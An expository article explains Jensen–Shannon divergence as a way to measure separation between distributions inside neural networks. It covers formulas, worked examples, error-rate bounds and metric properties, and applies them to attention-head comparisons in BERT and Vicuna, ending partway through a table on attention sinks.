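# Jensen–Shannon divergence as a measure of separation between distributions inside neural networks

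## The distributions being compared and the formula

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two or more probability distributions are. It is zero when the distributions are identical, does not depend on their order, and never exceeds 1 bit for two equally weighted distributions. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use it to check whether something inside a network differs between two conditions. The conditions can be two groups of inputs, such as French and English prompts, or two states of the model, such as before and after further training.

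Comparing a network's internals doesn't always involve probability distributions. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied what happens inside a language model when a user hints at race, gender or age without stating it. They built matched conversations from 50 scenarios, one version with hints (such as a mention of Kwanzaa) and one neutral version on the same topics, and ended each with the same request for five films. They took the model's internal vector at the last token of the request, subtracted the neutral version from the hinted one, and divided the length of the difference by the length of the vector for the request alone. This ratio tracked the change in the recommended films, with a correlation as high as 0.87 for one model and one kind of hint. It isn't a divergence between distributions, because nothing in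 it is a probability. To decide which layers to measure, they looked at how the hints affected the model's output distribution, where a JSD would make sense.

So before anyone can compute a JSD, they have to say what the outcomes are and where the probabilities come from.

### Four internal quantities

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a hidden state, a vector of activations that often has thousands of components. A single hidden state is not a probability distribution, because some components are negative and they don't sum to a fixed value. Applying a softmax would make the components positive and sum to one, but the results would not be probabilities of any outcomes. The hidden states from many inputs in one condition, however, are a sample from a probability distribution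 over the space of possible vectors. That distribution can't be observed directly, and estimating it is hard.

An attention row, by contrast, is already a distribution. Each layer contains attention heads, components that move information from one token position to another. For a given position, a head computes a weight for every position available to it, and a softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The outcomes of this distribution are token positions.

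The next-token distribution also needs no estimating. Its outcomes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the model's output layer assigns each one a probability. But the distributions being compared must come from matching positions in the text. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on arithmetic word problems under two kinds of prompt, one with an example of step-by-step reasoning and one with an example that went straight to the answer. Both examples contained the words "The answer is", which they used to find the position in each run where the model gives its answer. They copied some activations from the reasoning run into the other run, then used the JSD to measure how close the two runs' distributions were at that position. Without the shared phrase, they might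 have compared a prediction of the answer with a prediction of some word in the middle of a sentence.

The last quantity is the activation of one neuron over many inputs. "Neuron" here means a single component of a hidden state, as it does in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025). A neuron has one value for each input. Its values over a few thousand inputs that share a concept, such as news stories about sport, form a one-dimensional distribution whose shape the researcher has to estimate. Fereidouni and colleagues used a histogram-based density estimate. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes these distributions in a Llama model as roughly bell-shaped, with different concepts occupying different parts of a salient neuron's range and overlapping little. Fereidouni and colleagues found more mixed results in the models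 they plotted. The distributions for different concepts overlapped completely in some neurons and were partly or clearly separate in others.

Each input gives its own attention row or next-token distribution, so comparing two sets of prompts also requires choosing whether to average the distributions before or after computing the JSD. Suppose that under condition A the model answers "yes" to prompt 1 and "no" to prompt 2, with certainty both times, and under condition B it does the reverse. If you average within each condition first, both averages are half "yes" and half "no", and the JSD is 0. If you compute the JSD for each prompt and then average, you get 1 bit, the maximum. The first method measures change in the overall mix of answers, while the second measures change in the answers to the same prompts. Because the JSD is convex, averaging first can never give the larger figure, so when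 a paper reports a small JSD between averaged distributions, there may still be large differences on individual prompts that cancel in the average.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a distribution $p$ measures how uncertain its outcome is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

An outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy. A distribution with only one possible outcome has entropy 0, and a fair coin flip has entropy 1 bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.

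The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution, $q$, approximates another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to encode draws from $p$ with a code designed for $q$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, but it depends on their order and can be infinite.

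Both defects show up in a small example. Let $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $r = (0.8, 0.2, 0)$. These distributions are close, since $r$ only moves the last tenth of the probability onto the first outcome. $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$ is 0.154 bits, but $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$ contains the term $0.1\log_2(0.1/0)$ and is infinite. A code designed for $r$ has no codeword for the third outcome, which occurs one time in ten under $p$.

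Zeros of this kind are common in data. Dagan, Lee and Pereira's *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* cites work at IBM showing that, even after a sample of almost 366 million English words, 14.7% of the word triples in a new text can be expected to be absent from the sample. Probabilities estimated directly from counts would be zero for all of those triples. Empty bins in a histogram of a neuron's values cause the same problem. Next-token distributions seem less affected, because a softmax in exact arithmetic never produces a zero, but rounding can, and so can keeping only the most likely tokens. Even without a true zero, an outcome with probability 0.1 under $p$ and one in a billion under $q$ adds about 2.7 bits to $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ by itself. KL can therefore depend heavily on exactly how small a probability a model gives to tokens it will almost never produce.

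### The mixture and the two forms of the JSD

The JSD avoids this by never comparing $p$ with $q$ directly. It compares each of them with their mixture, the average $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The mixture gives each outcome at least half the probability that $p$ gives it, so the ratio $p(x)/m(x)$ can't exceed 2, its logarithm can't exceed 1 bit, and no term can become arbitrarily large. For the pair $p$ and $r$ above, the mixture is $(0.75, 0.2, 0.05)$ and the JSD is 0.052 bits, a sensible figure for two distributions that differ in where they put a tenth of their probability. The outcome that added 2.7 bits to the KL divergence adds 0.1 bits to $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$.

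If you write out the two KL divergences, the terms in $\log m(x)$ carry the combined weight $\tfrac12 p(x) + \tfrac12 q(x)$, which is $m(x)$ again. They add up to the entropy of the mixture, and this gives the second form:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q)$$

The JSD is the uncertainty of the pooled distribution minus the average uncertainty of the two distributions being compared. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise.

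This example uses $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ again, with $q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$. These could be two attention rows over three tokens or two predictions over a three-word vocabulary.

| Outcome | $p$ | $q$ | Mixture $m$ | $p\log_2(p/m)$ | $q\log_2(q/m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.565 | −0.200 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.200 | 0.565 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.365 | 0.365 |

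Each distribution lies 0.365 bits from the mixture, so the average of the two values, the JSD, is also 0.365 bits. (The two values usually differ, but they match here because $q$ is $p$ in reverse order.) The entropy form gives the same result, since $H(m)$ is 1.522 bits, $H(p)$ and $H(q)$ are both 1.157 bits, and the difference is 0.365. In nats the JSD is 0.253. Many papers instead report the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the JSD, because it is a metric and the JSD is not. Here it is 0.604 when the JSD is in bits. A figure of 0.25, 0.37 or 0.60 could therefore describe the same pair of distributions, so readers can't interpret it without knowing the unit and whether the paper took the square root.

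Some terms in the table are negative, which is normal because only the sums have to be zero or more. Ranking tokens by their contribution to a JSD therefore requires first adding the two halves for each token.

A rearrangement that Dagan and colleagues give is handy for long vocabularies. With $h(x) = -x\log_2 x$ and $C$ the set of outcomes to which both distributions give some probability,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = 1 + \tfrac12\sum_{x\in C}\bigl[h(p(x)+q(x)) - h(p(x)) - h(q(x))\bigr]$$

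in bits. Outcomes that only one side allows need no calculation at all. This also means that the formula runs without complaint on raw counts with gaps in them, although the answer still carries sampling error.

### Several distributions, unequal weights and continuous values

Nothing restricts the comparison to two distributions or to equal shares. For distributions $p_1,\dots,p_k$ with positive weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ that sum to one, the mixture is $m = \sum_i w_i p_i$ and

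$$\mathrm{JSD}_w(p_1,\dots,p_k) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,m) = H(m) - \sum_i w_i H(p_i)$$

Adding a third distribution $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$ to the worked example and giving each a weight of one third makes the mixture exactly uniform. The mixture's entropy is 1.585 bits and the average of the three entropies is 1.228 bits, so the JSD is 0.357 bits. Fereidouni and colleagues use this equal-weight version to compare a neuron's values across all the concepts in a dataset (up to 14) at once.

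Changing the weights changes the JSD even when the distributions stay the same. With weights of 0.75 on $p$ and 0.25 on $q$, the original pair has a JSD of 0.282 bits instead of 0.365. Someone can use these weights by accident if they pool all the observations from two conditions to form the mixture and one condition has three times as many prompts. Equal weights are the better default when the sizes of the prompt sets reflect only what was convenient to collect.

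A neuron's activation is continuous, so the formula uses densities and integrals instead of probabilities and sums. Nielsen (2021), in *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances*, notes that the entropy of a density can be negative, as it is for a narrow Gaussian (bell curve). The JSD still stays between its usual limits. If you divide all of a neuron's values by ten, every entropy in the formula falls by the same 3.3 bits, so the JSD doesn't change. Nielsen also points out that the JSD between two Gaussians has no closed formula, because the logarithm of their mixture doesn't simplify. Even a researcher who has fitted a Gaussian to a neuron's values for each concept therefore has to compute the JSD numerically.

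### Where the measure comes from

Jianhua Lin gave the measure its present name in 1991, in the paper that most later work cites. "Shannon" refers to Claude Shannon's entropy, and "Jensen" to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Nielsen points out that the statistician Robin Sibson had already covered the measure in 1969, as a special case of what he called the information radius.

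The JSD's older name, information radius, refers to the average divergence of $p$ and $q$ from their best common centre. The mixture $m$ is that centre because it uniquely minimises the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,c)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,c)$ over all distributions $c$, and the minimum is the JSD. Any other $c$ raises the average by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,c)$. In the worked example, a uniform $c$ gives an average of 0.428 bits, which is 0.063 bits more than the JSD.

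Dagan, Lee and Pereira used the measure in *Similarity-Based Methods For Word Sense Disambiguation* (1997), which they believed was its first use in statistical language processing. The task was to guess which of two verbs is more likely to take a given noun as its object when the training text contains neither pair. They represented each noun by its distribution over verbs and based the guess on nouns with similar distributions. A standard method that ignored similarity was wrong about 51% of the time, no better than chance. The similarity-based methods did almost 40% better, and the one using Jensen–Shannon divergence had the lowest error on every test set, though its lead over an older similarity measure was under one percentage point when the training data included word pairs seen only once.

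The 1997 paper adds the two KL divergences instead of averaging them, and calls the result the "total divergence to the average". This total is twice the JSD, so it would be 0.730 bits in the worked example.

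## What a value of the divergence tells you

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of two conditions, draws a single observation from that condition's distribution, and shows you only the observation. Before you see it, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about which condition was chosen. The JSD is the average number of bits by which seeing the observation reduces that uncertainty. In the worked example the JSD was 0.365 bits, so one observation removes, on average, a little over a third of the uncertainty.

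### Information about the condition

The general name for this quantity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $Z$ is the condition and $X$ the observation,

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z)$$

where $H(X\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about the observation that remains once you know the condition. If you don't know the condition, $X$ follows the mixture, so $H(X)$ is $H(m)$. If you do, $X$ follows $p$ half the time and $q$ half the time, so $H(X\mid Z)$ is $\tfrac12 H(p) + \tfrac12 H(q)$. The difference is the entropy form of the JSD.

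Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the JSD is also the 1 bit of uncertainty about the condition minus whatever remains after the observation:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = 1 - \sum_x m(x)\,H_2(\pi(x)), \qquad \pi(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the observation $x$ came from the first condition, and $H_2(t)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $t$. In the worked example, $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$. After outcome 1, the first condition has probability 7/8, which leaves 0.544 bits of uncertainty, and outcome 3 does the same for the second condition. Outcome 2 is equally likely under both conditions, so it leaves 1 bit. Outcomes 1 and 3 occur 80% of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.635 bits, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.365 again.

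For two equally weighted conditions, the JSD is 0 only if the distributions are identical, so that every observation leaves the odds at 50:50. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit only if no outcome is possible under both conditions, so that every observation identifies the condition. With $k$ equally weighted conditions, the maximum is $\log_2 k$ bits, which is 1.585 bits for three conditions and 3.81 bits for the 14 concepts in the largest comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues. A JSD of 0.9 bits is therefore close to complete separation for two conditions but under a quarter of the maximum for 14. With unequal weights, the maximum is the entropy of the weights, for example 0.811 bits for weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

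### From bits to error rates

An error rate is usually easier to interpret than a number of bits. The best achievable error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach when guessing the condition from one observation. The best strategy is to name the condition under which the observation is more probable. Österreicher and Vajda (2003), in *A New Class of Metric Divergences on Probability Spaces and Its Applicability*, give the resulting error in terms of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

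$$e^* = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(p,q)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

In the worked example the total variation distance is 0.6, so the best achievable error is 20%, against 50% for guessing blind.

The JSD doesn't determine this error, but it does limit it from both sides. After an observation $x$, the chance of a wrong guess is the smaller of $\pi(x)$ and $1-\pi(x)$. This is never more than half of $H_2(\pi(x))$, because the two are equal when $\pi(x)$ is 0, ½ or 1 and the entropy curve bulges upward in between. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, used this to prove that the best achievable error is at most half the average remaining uncertainty. In terms of the JSD, this is Lin's upper bound:

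$$e^* \le \tfrac12(1 - \mathrm{JSD})$$

The lower limit is Fano's inequality, which for two equally likely conditions is

$$H_2(e^*) \ge 1 - \mathrm{JSD}$$

It holds because, for a given overall error rate, the most uncertainty remains when every observation carries the same risk of a wrong guess.

At a JSD of 0.5 bits, the two inequalities allow any error from 11% to 25%, and there are pairs of distributions with this JSD at both ends of the range. The pair $p = (0.89, 0.11)$ and $q = (0.11, 0.89)$ has the lowest error. Every observation is fairly strong evidence for one condition, and the best guess is wrong 11% of the time. The pair $p = (½, ½, 0)$ and $q = (0, ½, ½)$ has the highest. Half of the observations identify the condition with certainty and the other half give no information about it, so the best guess is wrong for half of the uninformative observations, or 25% of the total.

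| JSD (bits) | Lowest possible $e^*$ | Highest possible $e^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.1% | 49.5% |
| 0.10 | 31.6% | 45.0% |
| 0.25 | 21.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.50 | 11.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.75 | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.90 | 1.3% | 5.0% |

These ranges are as narrow as they can be without more information about the distributions, because some pair of distributions attains each limit, as *On Metric Divergences of Probability Measures* (Vajda, 2009) shows. The paper also shows that the range is narrower when there are only two possible outcomes, such as a neuron being active or silent. At 0.5 bits, the highest possible error is then about 15% instead of 25%. The error reaches that 15% when the neuron is never active under one condition and active about 71% of the time under the other.

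Because the ranges overlap, ranking by JSD can disagree with ranking by error. The pair $(0.85, 0.15)$ and $(0.15, 0.85)$ has a JSD of 0.39 bits and a best achievable error of 15%. The pair in which half the observations are decisive has a higher JSD, 0.5 bits, but also a higher error, 25%. Carrara and Ernst (2017), in *On the Upper Limit of Separability*, give the same warning about particle physics, where the goal is to separate events of interest ("signal") from everything else ("background"). They note that the measurements with the highest JSD may not be best by other criteria, such as the rate of false signals, although they expect the discrepancy to be small in practice.

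If the classifier may abstain rather than answer every time, the half-decisive pair is better, because a classifier that answers only when certain will answer half the time and never be wrong. Hellman and Raviv also bound the error for classifiers that may abstain. At a JSD of 0.5 bits, a classifier that answers only when at least 90% sure gives a wrong answer on at most 10.7% of all observations, including those on which it abstains.

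These figures are for a single observation. With two independent observations from the pair $(0.89, 0.11)$ and $(0.11, 0.89)$, the JSD rises from 0.5 to 0.71 bits, but the best achievable error stays at 11%, because the second observation either agrees with the first, which leaves the guess unchanged, or cancels it, which leaves both distributions equally likely. A third observation can break the tie, and the error falls to 3.4%. So a neuron that separates two kinds of prompt poorly on a single token might still separate them well over a paragraph.

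The bounds on the error rate are looser for more than two conditions. With $k$ conditions, Hellman and Raviv's upper bound becomes $\frac{1}{2}(\log_2 k - \mathrm{JSD})$. For 14 concepts and a JSD of 1 bit, this is 1.4, which is no constraint because an error rate cannot exceed 1. For the three distributions of the previous section, with a JSD of 0.357 bits, the bounds allow an error rate between 32% and 61%, and the actual rate is 33%.

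### Why the divergence is not a metric

The square root of the JSD is a metric, but the JSD itself is not, although people often call it one. A metric has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which requires the direct distance between two points to be no longer than the route through a third. The JSD violates this for $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(½,½)$. The first two are 1 bit apart, but each is only 0.311 bits from the third, so the route through the third is just 0.623 bits. With square roots, the direct distance is still 1 and each half of the route is 0.558, for a total of 1.116, so the inequality holds for these points.

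Proofs that the square root of the JSD is always a metric date from the early 2000s. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced a bounded metric that they describe as a close relative of the JSD. In the same year, Österreicher and Vajda proved the metric property for a family of measures that includes the square root of the JSD. Fuglede and Topsøe (2004), in *Jensen–Shannon Divergence and Hilbert Space Embedding*, showed that all probability distributions can be placed as points in a space, usually with infinitely many dimensions, where the straight-line distance between two points is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Briët and Harremoës (2008) proved the same geometric result for a wider family of divergences. Methods that assume straight-line distances, such as many clustering algorithms, can therefore use the Jensen–Shannon distance directly.

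No power of the JSD above ½ satisfies the triangle inequality for all distributions. Okamura (2025), in *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, proves this with three coins whose probabilities of heads are slightly below ½, exactly ½ and slightly above ½. When the differences are small, the JSD between neighbouring coins is a quarter of the JSD between the outer two, so the two smaller values add up to only half of the larger one. Raising every value to a power $\alpha$ changes the ratio from a quarter to $4^{-\alpha}$. The triangle inequality then requires $2 \cdot 4^{-\alpha} \ge 1$, which holds only if $\alpha$ is ½ or less.

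When a distribution changes over a sequence, such as a series of checkpoints saved during training, the sum of the JSDs between successive steps can be much smaller than the JSD between the start and the end. For example, suppose a neuron's values have a bell-shaped distribution that moves a little in the same direction at each of ten steps, with a JSD of 0.01 bits per step. The sum is 0.10 bits, but the JSD between the start and the end is 0.60 bits. The square root of the JSD is a distance, so adding the square roots does give a valid upper limit. Each step has a distance of 0.1, so the distance between the start and the end can't exceed 1, and in this case it is 0.77.

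### Small shifts and saturation

The quartering in Okamura's proof is an instance of a general rule. When two distributions are close and neither gives a sizeable probability to outcomes that are almost impossible under the other,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) \approx \frac{1}{8\ln 2}\sum_x \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{m(x)}$$

in bits. The sum is a form of the chi-squared distance, and Endres and Schindelin likewise note that the square root of the chi-squared distance approximates their metric. If you double a small shift, the JSD becomes about four times as large and the Jensen–Shannon distance about twice as large. The KL divergence also grows with the square of a small shift, but it is about four times the JSD.

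Two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 show the whole range:

| Distance between means (standard deviations) | JSD (bits) | Jensen–Shannon distance | KL divergence (bits) | Best achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.209 | 0.18 | 40.1% |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.401 | 0.72 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.697 | 2.89 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.955 | 11.5 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 26.0 | 0.1% |

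A shift of half a standard deviation, which many fields would call a medium-sized effect, has a JSD of only 0.044 bits, so reading that value as "4% different" would understate the separation. Moving the means from four to six standard deviations apart adds only 0.08 bits, because at four standard deviations, an observation already leaves little uncertainty about the condition.

The JSD reaches its maximum when the two conditions have no possible outcomes in common, and moving the distributions further apart doesn't increase it. For example, if a neuron's values lie between 0 and 1 under one condition, the JSD is 1 bit whether its values under the other lie between 2 and 3 or between 100 and 101.

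The square rule fails when a shift makes new outcomes possible. If an outcome never occurs under one condition and occurs 1% of the time under the other, the JSD is 0.005 bits, and it grows roughly in proportion to that 1%. A change from 50% to 51% gives only 0.00007 bits, about a seventieth as much, although the total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases. The JSD is larger in the first case because the new outcome identifies the condition with certainty whenever it occurs. Even so, 0.005 bits is small enough that a reader can overlook a rare behaviour that occurs under only one condition.

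### Choosing between the JSD and other measures

KL divergence suits cases where one distribution is a fixed reference and the other is meant to reproduce it, such as when a researcher edits a model and wants to know how far its predictions have moved from the original. Its asymmetry then helps, because the researcher can choose which distribution's outcomes to average over. KL divergence also adds up over independent observations, so ten of them have ten times the KL divergence of one. The JSD can't do this because it has a maximum. KL divergence keeps growing where the JSD levels off, as the table shows, but it can be infinite.

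Total variation distance is the better choice for measuring only how often the best guess from one observation would be right. It is also a metric without needing a square root. Vajda notes that, up to a constant factor, it is the only f-divergence with this property. The f-divergences are a large family that includes KL divergence and the JSD. But total variation distance does not reflect how strong the evidence is. The pair $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 0.75)$ has a total variation distance of 0.5, the same as the half-decisive pair, but its JSD is 0.19 bits, compared with 0.5 bits for the half-decisive pair.

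Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the Gaussians above, it equals the distance between the means. For the neuron with values between 0 and 1, it is 2 when the other range is 2 to 3 and 100 when the other range is 100 to 101. It is therefore the right measure when the size of a shift matters, for example when the next layer's response depends on how large an activation is.

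The Wasserstein distance requires a meaningful distance between outcomes. Activation values have one, but tokens in a vocabulary don't have an obvious one. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the units. Dividing all the activations by ten makes it ten times smaller, so comparing neurons with different typical ranges requires rescaling their activations first. The JSD doesn't depend on how outcomes are arranged. In an attention row, moving weight from position 5 to position 6 changes the JSD as much as moving it to position 500, provided the probabilities involved are the same. This is a drawback for some questions but not others. The JSD is usually the best default for telling conditions apart, but when the outcomes are numbers and the JSD is close to its maximum, it helps to report the Wasserstein distance as well.

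### Merging outcomes and pooling prompts

By the data-processing inequality, applying the same procedure to the observations from both conditions can't increase the JSD. The procedure might be rounding, sorting values into bins, adding noise or running a classifier. Because it uses only the observation, it can't add information about which condition the observation came from.

Merging outcomes can lower the JSD. In the worked example, merging outcomes 2 and 3 lowers it from 0.365 to 0.296 bits. Merging outcomes 1 and 3 lowers it to 0, because both distributions then become $(0.8, 0.2)$. A low JSD between binned values may therefore result from the choice of bins. Merging leaves the JSD unchanged only when the merged outcomes have the same ratio of $p$ to $q$, since they then provide the same evidence about the condition.

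Carrara and Ernst turned this into a test of classifiers. An ideal classifier reduces many measurements to one score without changing the JSD, because it gives two inputs the same score only if they have the same likelihood ratio. If the scores have a lower JSD than the original measurements, the classifier has lost information that separates the classes. They tried this on data that included 25 simulated pairs of five-dimensional Gaussian samples at different separations, and on simulated searches for the Higgs boson. They report that in every test the JSD of the inputs predicted how much separation a neural network would reach. Likewise, the output of a probe (a simple classifier trained to predict the condition from hidden states) can't have a higher JSD than the hidden states.

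The JSD between two groups of prompts cannot rise from one layer to the next if the comparison includes the hidden states at all token positions together, because each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below. At a single position, the JSD can rise because attention brings in information from other positions. It can also rise when the comparison is between two states of the model with different weights, because the two sides are then processed differently.

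JSD is jointly convex, which is the reason for the earlier rule about averaging first. If you pool several pairs of distributions in the same proportions on both sides, the JSD of the pooled pair is at most the average of the separate JSDs, weighted by those proportions. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because pooling discards which pair each observation came from.

If two sets of prompts cover topics in different proportions, that difference alone can make the JSD between them positive. Suppose a neuron's values reveal whether a prompt is about sport or cooking, and that for each topic they have the same distribution in French and in English. The JSD between the languages is then 0 within each topic. But if 90% of the French prompts and 10% of the English prompts are about sport, the JSD between the languages with both topics pooled is 0.53 bits.

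### Reading a reported figure

Between them, the choices of unit, square root and average or sum give six versions of the worked example's figure, each with its own maximum:

| Version | Value | Maximum for two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| JSD in bits | 0.365 | 1 |
| JSD in nats | 0.253 | 0.693 |
| Square root of the JSD in bits | 0.604 | 1 |
| Square root of the JSD in nats | 0.503 | 0.833 |
| Sum of the KL divergences in bits | 0.730 | 2 |
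| Sum of the KL divergences in nats | 0.506 | 1.386 |

Two of the versions give almost the same number here, 0.503 and 0.506, so two papers reporting them would appear to agree. Vajda calls the sum in nats the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the name alone doesn't tell you which version a paper uses.

Function names don't reliably show whether code returns the JSD or its square root. The Java data-mining library ELKI has one class for the JSD and another, *SqrtJensenShannonDivergenceDistance*, for its square root, but both names end in "Distance". In Smile, another Java library, *JensenShannonDistance* returns the square root, although its documentation begins by defining the divergence.

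When the code is available, two test inputs are enough to identify the version. For $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the function returns the maximum in the table, which identifies every version except the JSD in bits and its square root, since both return 1. For $(1,0)$ and $(½,½)$, the JSD in bits is 0.311 and its square root is 0.558.

Without the code, you can still rule out some readings from the maximum possible value. A value of 0.8 for two conditions can't be a JSD in nats, and a value of 1.2 has to be a sum. With more than two conditions, some researchers divide by $\log_2 k$ so that the maximum is 1. A normalised value of 0.25 across 14 concepts is 0.95 bits, which for two conditions would be nearly complete separation. The error ranges given earlier apply only to the JSD in bits for two equally weighted conditions, so other figures need converting before you look them up.

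## Comparing attention patterns

Attention rows don't need to be estimated, so the difficulty in comparing them is making sure both rows have the same outcomes and deciding how to handle the one token that receives most of the weight in many heads.

### The procedure

One way to compare two heads in the same model is to run the model on a set of texts, compute the JSD between the heads' attention rows at each token position, and average over positions and texts. The formula applies directly because both rows cover the same positions. Some papers sum instead. If every pair of heads is compared on the same texts, summing doesn't change which pairs are closest, but the total grows with the amount of text.

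Comparing one head across two models also requires the heads to correspond. A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's heads, so the fifth head in one corresponds to the fifth head in the other. Heads in models trained from different random starting points don't correspond by position, so the researcher has to pair up similar heads or average all the heads in a layer. As with prompts, averaging before computing the divergence can hide differences.

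If the two conditions are different prompts, position 12 in one need not correspond to position 12 in the other. One solution is to compare attention only over a passage that both prompts contain, rescaling each row's weights on that passage to sum to one. Another is to sum the weights within categories of positions, such as "instruction" and "question", although this can lower the JSD.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares attention heads using cosine similarity instead of the JSD. It flattens each head's whole attention matrix into a vector, takes the cosine similarity between two such vectors, and averages over prompts. Rows that concentrate on one token have larger entries, so they dominate the cosine, whereas an average of JSDs weights every row equally.

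### A map of BERT's heads

Grouping heads by JSD goes back to Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?* BERT is an early transformer that reads a passage in both directions at once, and the version they studied has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. They recorded its attention on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each. They defined the distance between two heads as the sum, over all tokens, of the JSDs between the two heads' rows. They then used multidimensional scaling to place each head as a point on a flat map, with distances that match the computed ones as closely as possible.

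The heads formed several clear clusters, many of which matched behaviours that Clark and colleagues had already identified by other means. Heads in the same layer often lay close together. This slightly surprised them, because earlier work had found that machine translation models can improve when training pushes heads to behave differently. They suggested that attention dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training, might cause the redundancy.

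### Two nearly identical models as a reference

An average JSD of, say, 0.1 bits between two models' attention rows is hard to interpret on its own, because even trivial differences in training would give a figure above zero. In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) set a baseline by measuring the divergence between two releases of the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. The releases shared their training data and strategy and differed only in separators and in a detail of the loss computation. The researchers treated any divergence above this baseline as a relatively large change.

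By this standard, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention substantially in all three model families tested (LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna). Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. That training pushed the divergence above the reference only for the larger Vicuna. Putting an instruction, such as a request to translate into German, in front of the same sentences produced a divergence above the reference in all the models. In the deeper layers, this divergence fell for LLaMA but not for the instruction-tuned models, and a prefix of five random words didn't produce this pattern.

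The reference pair is a good idea, but one pair is a small sample of trivial differences. Gao and colleagues also used the 13-billion-parameter pair as the reference for the 7-billion-parameter models, because its divergence was lower and varied less than that of the smaller pair. They call this choice stricter, but a lower reference is easier to exceed, so it weakens their case that size matters and strengthens their case that instruction tuning matters little.

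The formula they print as the "J-S divergence" is half the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, with no mixture in it. This quantity has no upper bound, and for similar rows it is about four times the JSD. For the pair $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$ it is 1.68 bits, while the JSD is 0.365. Comparisons with the reference still make sense if both sides use the same formula, but the values can't be read as JSDs.

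Before comparing rows, one study dropped the start-of-text marker and rescaled the remaining attention weights, because the human readers in another part of the study never saw the marker. This step can change the result completely.

### The attention sink

Each row of attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to distribute its full weight even at positions where it has no useful function. In many trained models, most of the weight at these positions goes to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much of the attention regardless of content.

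In BERT, the main sink is the separator token that ends each passage, which receives over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. Clark and colleagues suspected that attending to it is a way of doing nothing when a head's function doesn't apply to a word. For instance, in a head that links direct objects to their verbs, most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues found that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators have very little effect on BERT's outputs.

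A researcher can keep the sink in the row, or drop it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, show that the choice can reverse a comparison. Their example has three heads and three tokens, with the sink first:

$$p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02),\quad q = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06),\quad r = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08)$$

$p$ and $q$ both divide their attention to the two non-sink tokens 4:1, and $r$ divides it 1:4, but $p$ and $r$ have the same sink share.

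| Pair | JSD with the sink | JSD without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | 0.047 bits (0.0324 nats) | 0 |
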